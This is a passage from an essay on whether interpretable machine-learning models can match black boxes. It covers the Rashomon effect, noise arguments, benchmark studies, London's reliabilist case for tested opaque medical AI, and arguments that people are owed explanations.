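In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. To define it exactly, let F be the set of all models under consideration, L(f) the error rate of a model f, and f\* the best model in F. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

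R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

If the best model is wrong in 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong in at most 31% of cases.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model because complicated functions are often close to simple ones. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, deleting the second term of 0.5x + 0.01x⁷ changes the result by at most 0.01 and leaves a straight line. A Rashomon set large enough to include every function within 0.01 of the original therefore includes the line. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of about the same accuracy exists.

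This view holds only if simple models can perform nearly as well as complicated ones, and the existence of many good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is simple. For example, engineers who train an image-recognition network several times from different random starting points get different networks that perform about equally well. There must be an enormous number of such networks, but nobody has found one simple enough to write out in a few lines.

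### How noise favours simple models

Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Rudin co-wrote, attributes their size to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on things that no court record contains, such as whether he happens to find a job. The paper describes four steps from this noise to a simple model.

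First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and noise then flips each recorded outcome with probability 0.2. The model now disagrees with the record when it was wrong and the outcome stayed the same, or when it was right and the outcome flipped. That happens in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 of cases. The variance of an error that occurs with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

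By the same calculation, noise brings more models into the Rashomon set. A second model that was wrong in 14% of cases is now wrong in 28.4%. Its error rate was 4 percentage points higher than the first model's and is now only 2.4 points higher, so it falls within a tolerance of 3 points.

In the second step, more variable errors make performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the Rashomon set satisfies

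L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) · ln(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) · ln(|R|/δ))

L̂(f) is the model's error rate on the training data, L(f) is its true error rate, n is the number of training records, |R| is the number of models in the Rashomon set, and σ² is the largest variance of the error among those models. The right-hand side limits how far a model's true error rate can exceed its training error rate. This limit grows with σ², which grows with noise.

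The third step depends on the analyst, who tests her model on held-out cases, sees that it does worse than in training, and switches to a simpler type of model that generalizes better. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four real datasets by adding noise and then choosing a decision tree's size by its performance on held-out data. The more noise they added, the smaller the best tree became.

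The last step is that simpler classes contain a larger fraction of models that are close to the best in their class. On 19 datasets, this fraction fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables. With many good models to choose from, the analyst may find one that is simpler still. In a separate test on 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees generally rose when the researchers flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes.

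Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than proofs do. Their bound suggests that the argument weakens as n grows, because n appears in the denominator of both terms. The following table uses made-up values, with a million models in the Rashomon set and δ = 0.05, and the variances from the example above.

| Training records | Limit on the gap, variance 0.09 | Limit on the gap, variance 0.19 |
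|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.6 percentage points | 9.2 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |

With a thousand records, an analyst could lose a lot of accuracy to noise, so she has good reason to simplify her model. With a million records, her complicated model will do nearly as well on new cases as in training, even though the outcomes are just as noisy, so she would have much less reason to give it up.

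### Comparisons across many datasets

People often cite a comparison by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp as evidence that interpretable models are usually good enough. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports that a more explainable model could replace a black box without any loss of accuracy on 70% of nearly 100 datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* puts the share at "almost 70 percent" of datasets from fields such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction.

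The study used 90 datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The readable models, each limited to seven elements, were decision trees, lists of rules and logistic regressions, which add up weighted facts to estimate a probability. The black boxes included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained every model on three quarters of each dataset and tested it on the remaining quarter.

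The study's results are less favourable to readable models than the popular accounts suggest. The best black box beat the best readable model on about 69% of the datasets, as scored by F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This fits the popular claim only if many of those wins were too small to count. Many probably were, since the study describes the loss in performance from using a readable model as small for most datasets and very large for a few. But neither popular account defines how small a loss has to be to count as none. The study supports trying a readable model first, and also checking it against a black box, in case the dataset is one of the few where the loss is large.

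The researchers also found black boxes useful for building readable models. Small models trained to imitate the best black box did slightly better on average than those trained on the recorded outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. Rudin, too, accepts black boxes for finding out what level of accuracy is possible.

The result also depends on which readable models people try. Breiman thought accurate models generally had to be complex, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the simple models he had in mind were probably linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s. A linear model must change a person's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, whereas an additive model can let it fall through the twenties and then level off. The additive model is still readable, and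 it fits what criminologists know much more closely.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number, two methods usually performed best: a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and no dataset property the researchers measured reliably predicted which would perform best. An analyst who gets a poor result from one interpretable method on such a problem should therefore try others. This takes computing time, and in the study the methods that do the most to keep a model small took significantly longer to train.

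Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, so their results can't show whether readable models are as accurate. They cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mostly of additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Neither Billa and colleagues nor the INSEAD study tested a newer kind of opaque model, which developers pretrain on many other tables before users apply it to their own. Such a model might widen the accuracy gap, especially on small datasets, where it can draw on what it learned from other tables.

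### Images, language and games

Rudin has much less evidence where the data are pixels or words. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that some fields contain hidden patterns, meaning complicated combinations of inputs that help with prediction but that nobody can state simply. Rudin answers that if a black box can find a pattern, an interpretable model might find it too.

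Crook and colleagues base their reply on the history of the field. For decades, researchers got poor results in image recognition and language processing with features they had designed by hand or derived with simple general methods. Performance improved greatly once neural networks learned their own features from large amounts of data, as it also did in strategy games such as Go. Even a task that people understand well can be impossible to put into rules. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a chair, but nobody can define one in terms of pixel brightness.

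This argument, like Suzuki and Wang's about writing text, rests on failed attempts to find a simple model, so somebody could still find one. But the argument is fairly strong because many capable people have tried for a long time. INSEAD Knowledge also accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as face detection and chatbots.

Rudin proposes a different kind of interpretability for images. Her colleagues built a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might match the new bird's head to a clay-colored sparrow's and its throat to another sparrow's, then add up the similarities to reach a decision. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. A birdwatcher can check whether the matches look sensible. But the network learned for itself what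 counts as similar, and the matches don't reveal how it judges that, so people can follow the last step but mostly not the steps before it.

### Noise and chaos

Rudin attributes the difference between tables and images to noise. In a noisy problem, identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when two men of the same age and record leave prison and only one is arrested again. In a problem without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, the input determines the answer. She writes that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks but have made no progress on many noisy problems.

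In a chaotic system, how well a measurement determines the outcome depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. With the logistic map, a good measurement of the starting value nearly determines the first few steps, much as a photograph is enough to tell whether there is a chair in it. After fifty steps the measurement is useless, and the best available forecast is how often different values occur in the long run, which anybody can read.

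The atmosphere should behave similarly. Tomorrow's weather depends largely on today's, which forecasters measure in great detail, and a model can learn from decades of records. Because there is little noise and a lot of data, the argument of Semenova and colleagues gives no reason to expect a simple model to do as well as a complex one. The weather on a particular day six months from now is mostly noise to today's forecaster, so it is hard to improve on the average for the season.

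Whether a readable model will be good enough depends more on how much of the outcome the available data determine, and how many past cases there are to learn from, than on whether the field is chaotic. The data available for predicting reoffending determine little of the outcome. In short-range weather forecasting, the data determine much of the outcome and there are many past cases.

Even a field with little noise and plenty of data may not need a black box. The logistic map, for example, follows a one-line rule. Weather forecasters can also write down the physical equations and have a computer solve them. The noise argument doesn't establish which of these approaches will forecast best. Rudin's evidence doesn't either, because her experience is with courts, hospitals, power grids and credit.

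Rudin does give one example involving the air. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed ratings from a company's secret machine learning model that rated the air ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin thinks the government's ordinary air quality index would have been reliable. But nobody outside the company could find out why the model failed, so the case is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

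### The asthma patients

Rudin also expects people to catch mistakes in a model they can read. The standard example comes from Rich Caruana, a machine learning researcher, and his colleagues, who compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below the average. The model learned that asthmatic patients tended to survive, but not that the treatment had saved them. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide who could safely go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed care. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred less accurate but more transparent models, in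 which they could adjust the weight of asthma to match what doctors knew.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who thinks that careful testing matters more than explanation in medicine, replies that the neural network was right, because asthmatic patients were less likely to die given the care that hospitals normally provided. The prediction was wrong only if read as an estimate of who would be in most danger without that care. Nobody could work that out from the records for any patient, because every outcome reflected the treatment the patient received. If the records had described the treatments fully, London adds, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatic patients are in great danger outside intensive care. The original predictions can also legitimately be used to find patients who are likely to die despite standard care and might benefit from more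 of it.

London's point also counts against the repair, because adjusting the weight of asthma corrects only the distortion that doctors had noticed. If hospitals also treated people with heart disease faster, heart disease would look safer than it is, and somebody would have to notice that separately. London warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes and use it for untested purposes.

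His remedy is to specify the decision that a model is for, test the model on that decision, and not use it for others. That would have protected the asthmatic patients only if somebody had realised that predicting deaths under normal care was different from deciding who needed care. The network would have passed an ordinary test on held-out records, because the asthmatic patients in them had received the same treatment as those in the training data and would have survived at the same high rate. A doctor who saw that a model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk would have known at once that something was wrong, but she would not have recognised a similar error about a factor whose true effect medicine had not yet discovered.

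## The view that tested reliability can replace explanation

London's reply to the pneumonia case is part of a general argument he published in 2019. He thinks that where people know little about causes, they should trust carefully tested results more than the theories offered to explain them. He argues that a general rule requiring AI systems in such fields to be explainable has no good basis and could harm patients.

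### Treatments that worked and theories that failed

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows how its materials behave and can calculate the stresses accurately enough. Her explanation is good evidence that the bridge is safe, since the theory behind it is nearly complete. Doctors seldom have theories that complete. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

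Treatments based on plausible theories have harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, when many expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. They developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London also reports that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and that half of those that reach phase III, the large final trials, fail there.

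Researchers can learn from a trial that a treatment works without knowing why, by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who did not. Theory still seems useful for choosing which drugs to test. Developers choose candidates partly on the basis of theory, and although about nine in ten fail, compounds picked at random would presumably fail far more often.

London adds that doctors' own decisions are often opaque. Patients in a clinic differ from those in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, sex and other illnesses using judgment she may not be able to explain, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites decades of work by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued that algorithms often outperform doctors at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. He concludes that when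 a person and a machine can do the same task, people should use whichever is more accurate and reliable. However, the algorithms Meehl and Dawes had in mind were simple, so their work supports Rudin's readable models at least as well as it supports black boxes.

A hospital that chooses a less accurate system will miss some diseases that it could have caught. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else that makes up for this harm. His argument applies only where the simpler model is less accurate. If Rudin is right that readable models often do equally well, London's argument gives no reason to use a black box in those cases.

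### The conditions

London would not accept a system just because it scored well on old records. He attaches four conditions:

- As in the pneumonia case, developers should name the decision that the system is for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses.
- They should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down.
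- Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow new patients and measure results that matter to them, such as survival.
- After that, hospitals should keep auditing it as medical practice changes.

In his earlier essay he also wants the testers to be independent of the developers, and regulators to enforce strict standards.

A system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why the third condition is needed. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a 2021 investigation of a model sold by Epic, a medical software company. The investigators found that the model performed worse than the company had claimed, raised many false alarms, and relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. A model like this can appear accurate on old records because patients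 whose doctors order the test have sepsis more often than other patients. But an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered the test gives her no new information. Researchers who measured whether the alerts saved lives would discover this even if they could not see inside the model.

Hackstadt blames the model's opacity for hiding the flaw, and someone who could read the model might have noticed it sooner. But it took outside scrutiny to reveal the flaw, and London's conditions would have required such scrutiny before hospitals relied on the model.

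### The opaque surgeon

The best-known statement of this view comes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks. In 2020 he asked people to imagine a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. At those rates, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures per 1,000 patients.

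This argument is strong if the testers measured the 90% cure rate on patients like those the AI surgeon will treat. Suppose the AI surgeon cures 95% of early cancers and 70% of advanced ones, and its trial included mostly early cancers. At a second hospital that treats mostly advanced cancers, its cure rate would be lower than 90%.

| | Cure rate | Patients in the trial | Patients at the second hospital |
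|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 95% | 800 | 200 |
| Advanced cancers | 70% | 200 | 800 |
| Total cured | | 900 | 750 |

If the second hospital's own surgeons cure 800 of the same 1,000 patients, switching to the AI surgeon would mean 50 fewer cures, even though the 90% figure was accurate where the testers measured it. The hospital can avoid the mistake by comparing cure rates separately for each stage of the disease. To do that, it needs to know that the stage matters, which is a fact about cancer, but it doesn't need to know how the AI surgeon works.

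### Trust based on the process

Some philosophers hold a theory of knowledge that fits London's view. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A woman with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she has never heard of the retina.

*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applied this idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. In its example, if a reliable machine makes a good espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may have been luck. Durán and Jongsma extended the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that doctors are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable system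 produced it.

To judge whether the system is reliable, they use four indicators from the earlier work:

- Engineers compare its answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check that its results are not an accident of one simplifying assumption, which is called robustness analysis.
- They consider how well similar methods have worked in the past.
- Experts in the field evaluate the system and its results.

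Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation can't replace this work. If a second program explains the opaque one, people need a reason to trust the second program, which they may also be unable to follow. This is a fair objection to many post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a list of four rules like the one for predicting arrests, because people can read the list without a second program. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They argue that trust doesn't require it, but later they recommend it as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability.

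They distinguish sharply between trusting a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable system finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Out of caution, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors believe the prediction, but they still have to decide which risk is worse.

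### When high accuracy is not enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) goes further than his earlier work in arguing that good performance is necessary but insufficient. He sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people through debate, testing and repetition.

Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions and the rest of people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. Durán puts the network's accuracy at about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as chance. This suggests that the original network had found some real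 difference between the two sets of photographs and had not merely memorised them. Durán nevertheless says that nobody could be justified in calling someone a criminal on the basis of facial traits alone, however accurate the network was, because it had no connection to what researchers know about the causes of crime.

London could make the simpler objection that the network's 95% accuracy on the photographs did not measure how well it would do the task for which the police would use it. About 40% of the photographs showed criminals, a much higher share than in the population of a city. Suppose the network is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everybody else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 of the criminals, but also 495 of the other 9,900 people, so about five in six of the people it flags will be innocent.

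Durán's own claim is harder to accept. If the network had correctly identified criminals among ordinary passers-by for years, in tests run by people who expected it to fail, that record would surely be some reason to believe its results, and a reason to investigate what it was detecting. Whether the police should arrest anyone on that basis is a separate question.

Durán allows that a system containing no scientific theory can earn trust if other researchers later test its outputs. He thinks systems built on established science need the same scrutiny. One such system, BenevolentAI, combined medical data with biological models of how genes relate to the effects of drugs, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers who had proposed it largely accepted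 the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the resulting trust as provisional, because a reliable process gives people "defeasible reasons", which new evidence can overturn, to use its outputs when making decisions.

### Interpretability as a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is mostly a means to other ends, such as catching errors, preventing discrimination or justifying reliance on a system, and that people can often reach those ends in other ways. For instance, a regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can examine the training data and compare how the system treats similar applicants from different groups. This could reveal more than an explanation of how the system reached one refusal.

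Her approach is useful for weighing the objections to London, because each of them rests on some purpose that explanations are supposed to serve.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A system can pass its tests by relying on something irrelevant. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes a well-known image recogniser that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It does well as long as the photographs of wolves have snow in them, but it calls a husky in the snow a wolf. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) grants that on a simple reliabilist view, people are justified in believing a very accurate model, but argues that robustness matters as well. If a different background would have reversed one of the recogniser's correct answers, that answer was correct partly by luck.

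London's supporters can reply that a better test would catch this. The recogniser would fail on photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, so nobody would need to examine its internal workings. But somebody has to think of snow first, and a picture highlighting the pixels the system relied on would immediately suggest it. So explanations can help people design tests, even if the test results justify the trust. Only the people who test the system need explanations for this purpose, not every patient.

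### Rare errors and changed conditions

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to reliabilism on the grounds that a single dreadful error can be reason enough to stop trusting a system, however good its average performance. Durán replies that people should find out what sort of error it was, and suggests running the system again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic and needs fixing; otherwise it may have been bad luck.

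This reply is of limited help. Most software gives the same answer for the same input, so a design mistake will recur every time that input is run. Repeating the run can distinguish such mistakes from temporary faults in the machine, but it doesn't show how many other inputs would produce the same mistake. A better reply is that tests should measure harm as well as count errors, so that one fatal mistake weighs more than a hundred trivial ones. Testers would still need enough cases to catch very rare mistakes.

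Distribution shift is a more serious problem. Durán's example is a face recogniser that works well until a pandemic makes everyone wear masks. He thinks people should suspend their trust in the system until the masks come off or engineers adapt it, but should not conclude that it was never reliable. This advice is sensible when the change is as obvious as mask-wearing.

A good record in one setting is often not enough to show that a system will be reliable in another. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996 because engineers had reused software from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. The software tried to store a number related to the rocket's sideways speed in a space that was too small for it, although the number had always fitted on Ariane 4. The software's record on the older rocket did not prevent the failure, and neither did the engineers' ability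 to read every line of the program. Durán notes that a formal check of the code would have found the problem, and such a check depends on being able to state exactly what the code does.

Durán gives a medical example, IBM's cancer adviser Watson for Oncology. He contrasts its success in the United States with its results in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. He takes this as evidence that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. That is plausible, but disagreement with local doctors doesn't by itself prove that Watson was wrong. Showing that would require comparing patients' outcomes.

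### Bias in the average

A high average can also hide bad results for a minority. Suppose 100 of Hinton's 1,000 patients have a rare blood disorder. The AI surgeon cures 30 of them and 870 of the other 900, while the human surgeon cures 70 of them and 730 of the others. The totals are still 900 and 800, but a patient with the disorder should choose the human. A hospital that knew this could cure 940 patients by sending those 100 to the human and the rest to the AI.

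The hospital can discover this by testing if it thinks to report results separately for people with the disorder. People can check for differences by age, sex and race because they already suspect them. Durán describes a patient called Kathryn. NarxCare, an American system that scores the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged her because her pets' prescriptions were recorded under her name. Few testers would have thought to report results separately for people with sick pets, but Kathryn's doctors could have found the error by checking her medical history. Durán therefore wants human scrutiny to be able to override the system's record in critical cases, which he calls a partial return to a theory of knowledge centred on people.

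Someone has to suspect that a score is wrong before it can be corrected, and a bare number gives them little basis for doing so. With a list of the prescriptions behind the score, they could have traced the error to the pets.

### Whether software is like a drug

London's argument depends heavily on the comparison with aspirin and lithium. The obvious objection is that software and its inputs can change much faster than drugs and human bodies do. A lithium tablet contains the same element as it did fifty years ago, and human bodies have changed little since then. A company can alter its software overnight, and even if it doesn't, the software may receive different inputs because the hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it records symptoms.

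Hospitals can deal with the first of these problems by freezing the version that passed the trial, so that it stays as fixed as a drug's molecule, and requiring new tests before any update. Changing inputs are harder to control, but drugs have a similar problem. Penicillin's chemistry has not changed since the 1940s, yet it no longer cures many infections it used to, because bacteria have evolved resistance. Doctors respond by monitoring resistance, much like the continuing audit that London requires for AI. AI and drugs differ here in degree, which affects how often hospitals must repeat the tests.

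A more important difference seems to be that a drug trial usually tests one substance at a few doses, while an AI system may give different advice to every patient. A trial can establish that patients do better on average when doctors follow the advice, but each recommendation may rest on a combination of facts that no patient in the trial had. Even with drugs, a good average can hide a danger to a few people. Aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. They found the link by comparing children who fell ill with children who did not, which supports London's preference for evidence over theory. But the example also shows that a rare harm can go unnoticed for decades in a product that nearly everyone considers well tested.

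### Where medical opinion stands

Writers on medical AI generally accept that systems need testing but disagree about whether testing is enough. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, say their critics' most prominent worry is about the merits of computational reliabilism, particularly as an alternative to transparency. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, reports London's charge of lethal prejudice and also lists opposing concerns, including that opacity may hide errors and biases and make it unclear who is responsible for harm.

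Hackstadt, a student intern in health care ethics writing in March 2026, puts rigorous validation first and interpretable design second. When a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model, he would offer hospitals both. He would allow post hoc explanations to check a whole model for bias, but never to explain an individual prediction to a patient.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks opacity is a problem where it could prevent people from ensuring that a model works on new patients, or from finding the best way to combine a doctor's judgment with the model's output. London's conditions directly address the first problem. As an example of the second, a doctor may know that her patient has stopped taking a medicine that the records still list. If she can't tell whether the system's advice depended on that medicine, she doesn't know whether to overrule it. A study comparing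 doctors who use the system with doctors who work alone could show whether the combination helps on average, but not whether she should overrule the advice for this patient.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that if doctors may prescribe a drug without being able to explain how it works, they could also be justified in relying on a generally reliable AI system. But it objects that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures, and that an opaque system leaves patients without answers to important questions about their treatment.

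## The view that explanations are needed whatever the accuracy

Some people want explanations even from a system that has passed every test London asks for. They argue that a model that is more accurate on its own can lead to worse decisions once people have to oversee it, correct its mistakes and answer for them. An experiment could refute that claim, but not their other one, that people are owed explanations. They think a bank that refuses someone a loan owes her a reason, even if giving one does nothing to improve the bank's decisions.

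### When people have to use the system

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, begins by granting that only results matter. He points out that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes work, so an accurate system helps only if that person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

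People are often bad at this. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% without the system. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one.

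Much depends on the person. Suppose a doctor is right about whether a patient has a disease 80% of the time, a system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right about 720, only the system is right about 180, only the doctor is right about 80, and both are wrong about 20.

| What the doctor does when she and the system disagree | Correct diagnoses |
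|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 800 |
| Switches 28% of the time, at random | 828 |
| Always takes the system's answer | 900 |
| Always picks whichever answer is right | 980 |

To do better than the system, she has to pick the right answer in more than 180 of the 260 disagreements. The system's accuracy figure won't help her do this, because it is the same for every patient. An explanation might help, for example by showing that the diagnosis depends on a medicine she knows the patient has stopped taking. Buijsman admits that most experiments with existing explanation methods have found little or no benefit, but he blames the methods.

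Someone who cares only about results could conclude the opposite, that the hospital should tell the doctor always to follow the system. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the grounds of results. The trials London wants would show whether the results do improve. So the experiments are a good reason to distrust an accuracy score that developers obtained without any doctors, but not an opaque system that has improved survival in real clinics.

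Trials help less with mistakes that appear after a system is in use. Buijsman cites Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The cause is easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. When the cause is less obvious, it is harder for developers to prevent the next mistake and for whoever relied on the system to account for what happened, as an army would have to after striking the wrong target. But Buijsman allows that the hope of preventing mistakes this way may be partly wishful thinking, since developers who know the cause often can't do much except retrain the system on different data.

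Doctors may also decline to use an opaque system. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, cite research on people who keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. People do this most often when they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 80% of patients correctly. If 30% of doctors used a black box that is right 92% of the time, 1,000 patients would get 836 correct diagnoses. If 80% of doctors used a readable model that is right 88% of the time, the patients would get 864.

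Hatherley and colleagues therefore argue against London, using his own phrase, that always preferring the more accurate system may itself be a lethal prejudice. Even if the doctors' preferences are unreasonable, designers have to take them into account. Some doctors don't need great accuracy. A participant in one study wanted the system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues don't want hospitals to ban black boxes, and they accept that the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them.

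This argument depends on attitudes that could change. Doctors may grow used to an opaque model after a few years of good results, and it would then lead to more correct diagnoses than a less accurate model that can be explained. A patient harmed by the less accurate model could also fairly complain that the hospital should have trained its doctors to use the opaque one.

### What a refused borrower can do with a reason

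The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Buijsman describes it, this includes being able to present one's interests, plan ahead within a system of rules, and hold others to account for mistakes and unfairness.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her only that its system is 95% accurate. Of every 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would not. If the system judges 95% of each group correctly, it refuses 45 people who would have repaid and 95 who would not have. She may be sure that she is one of the 45, but she cannot show it from the accuracy figure.

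Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused her because its records show three missed payments last year. She can check the records, since the bank may have confused her with someone of the same name. If the records are right, she can dispute the reasoning, perhaps by pointing out that she was in hospital at the time and paid everything once she got home. If the reasoning is fair, she can pay on time for a year and apply again, or try a lender that gives missed payments less weight.

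Buijsman points out that someone refused by an AI system could find mistaken records with only a list of the data, but he sees no substitute for an explanation when she wants to dispute the reasoning. The explanation also has to give the system's actual reason. If it blames late payments when the system refused her for something else, she could pay on time for a year and be refused again.

Her complaint could also improve the bank's decisions. The bank learns when it has lent to someone who defaults, but not when it has refused someone who would have repaid. It can't find these mistaken refusals in its own records unless it sometimes lends to people it would normally refuse. Complaints are one of the few other ways to find them, and applicants who know why the bank refused them can make better complaints.

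The claim about what people are owed doesn't depend on this benefit. The legal theorists Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie argue that a fair procedure must let defendants speak and present evidence even when this isn't necessary to reach the right result. Most people would probably object to a court that convicted defendants without hearing them, even if it made fewer mistakes than other courts. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations, even if they do so for the common good.

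These arguments give people a reason to want explanations however good the results are, but they don't establish how much accuracy to give up for them. They also seem stronger for loans than for surgery. A borrower who gets an explanation can change her behaviour or dispute the bank's rule, whereas Hinton's cancer patient could do little with an account of how the AI surgeon chose where to cut. But she could use an explanation of why it recommended the operation. She may care more about keeping her voice than about living two years longer, and she would want to know whether the recommendation took that into account.

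### Explaining the decision without explaining the system

Buijsman thinks nobody can yet explain opaque systems well enough to satisfy these arguments, but he doesn't conclude that people should stop using them for important decisions. He suggests giving the system a task that lets a person explain the final decision without mentioning the system.

One of his examples is a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting possibilities to consider and tests to run, rather than by estimating whether the patient has the condition. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she can interpret and explain to the patient. Another example is a health insurer whose system scores claims and automatically pays those with high scores, since people are unlikely to demand a reason for being paid. An employee examines the remaining claims without the system's help, so a person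 can explain every rejection.

This solution is attractive, but it leaves some decisions unexplained. If the employee rejects a claim, the claimant may ask why the insurer paid her neighbour for the same treatment, and the answer might be that the system gave the neighbour a high score for reasons nobody knows. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed a patient's illness, the doctor can explain her diagnosis but not why nobody ordered the test. The arrangement is also impossible when the system has to act by itself, as when a car brakes automatically.

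### The charge of a double standard

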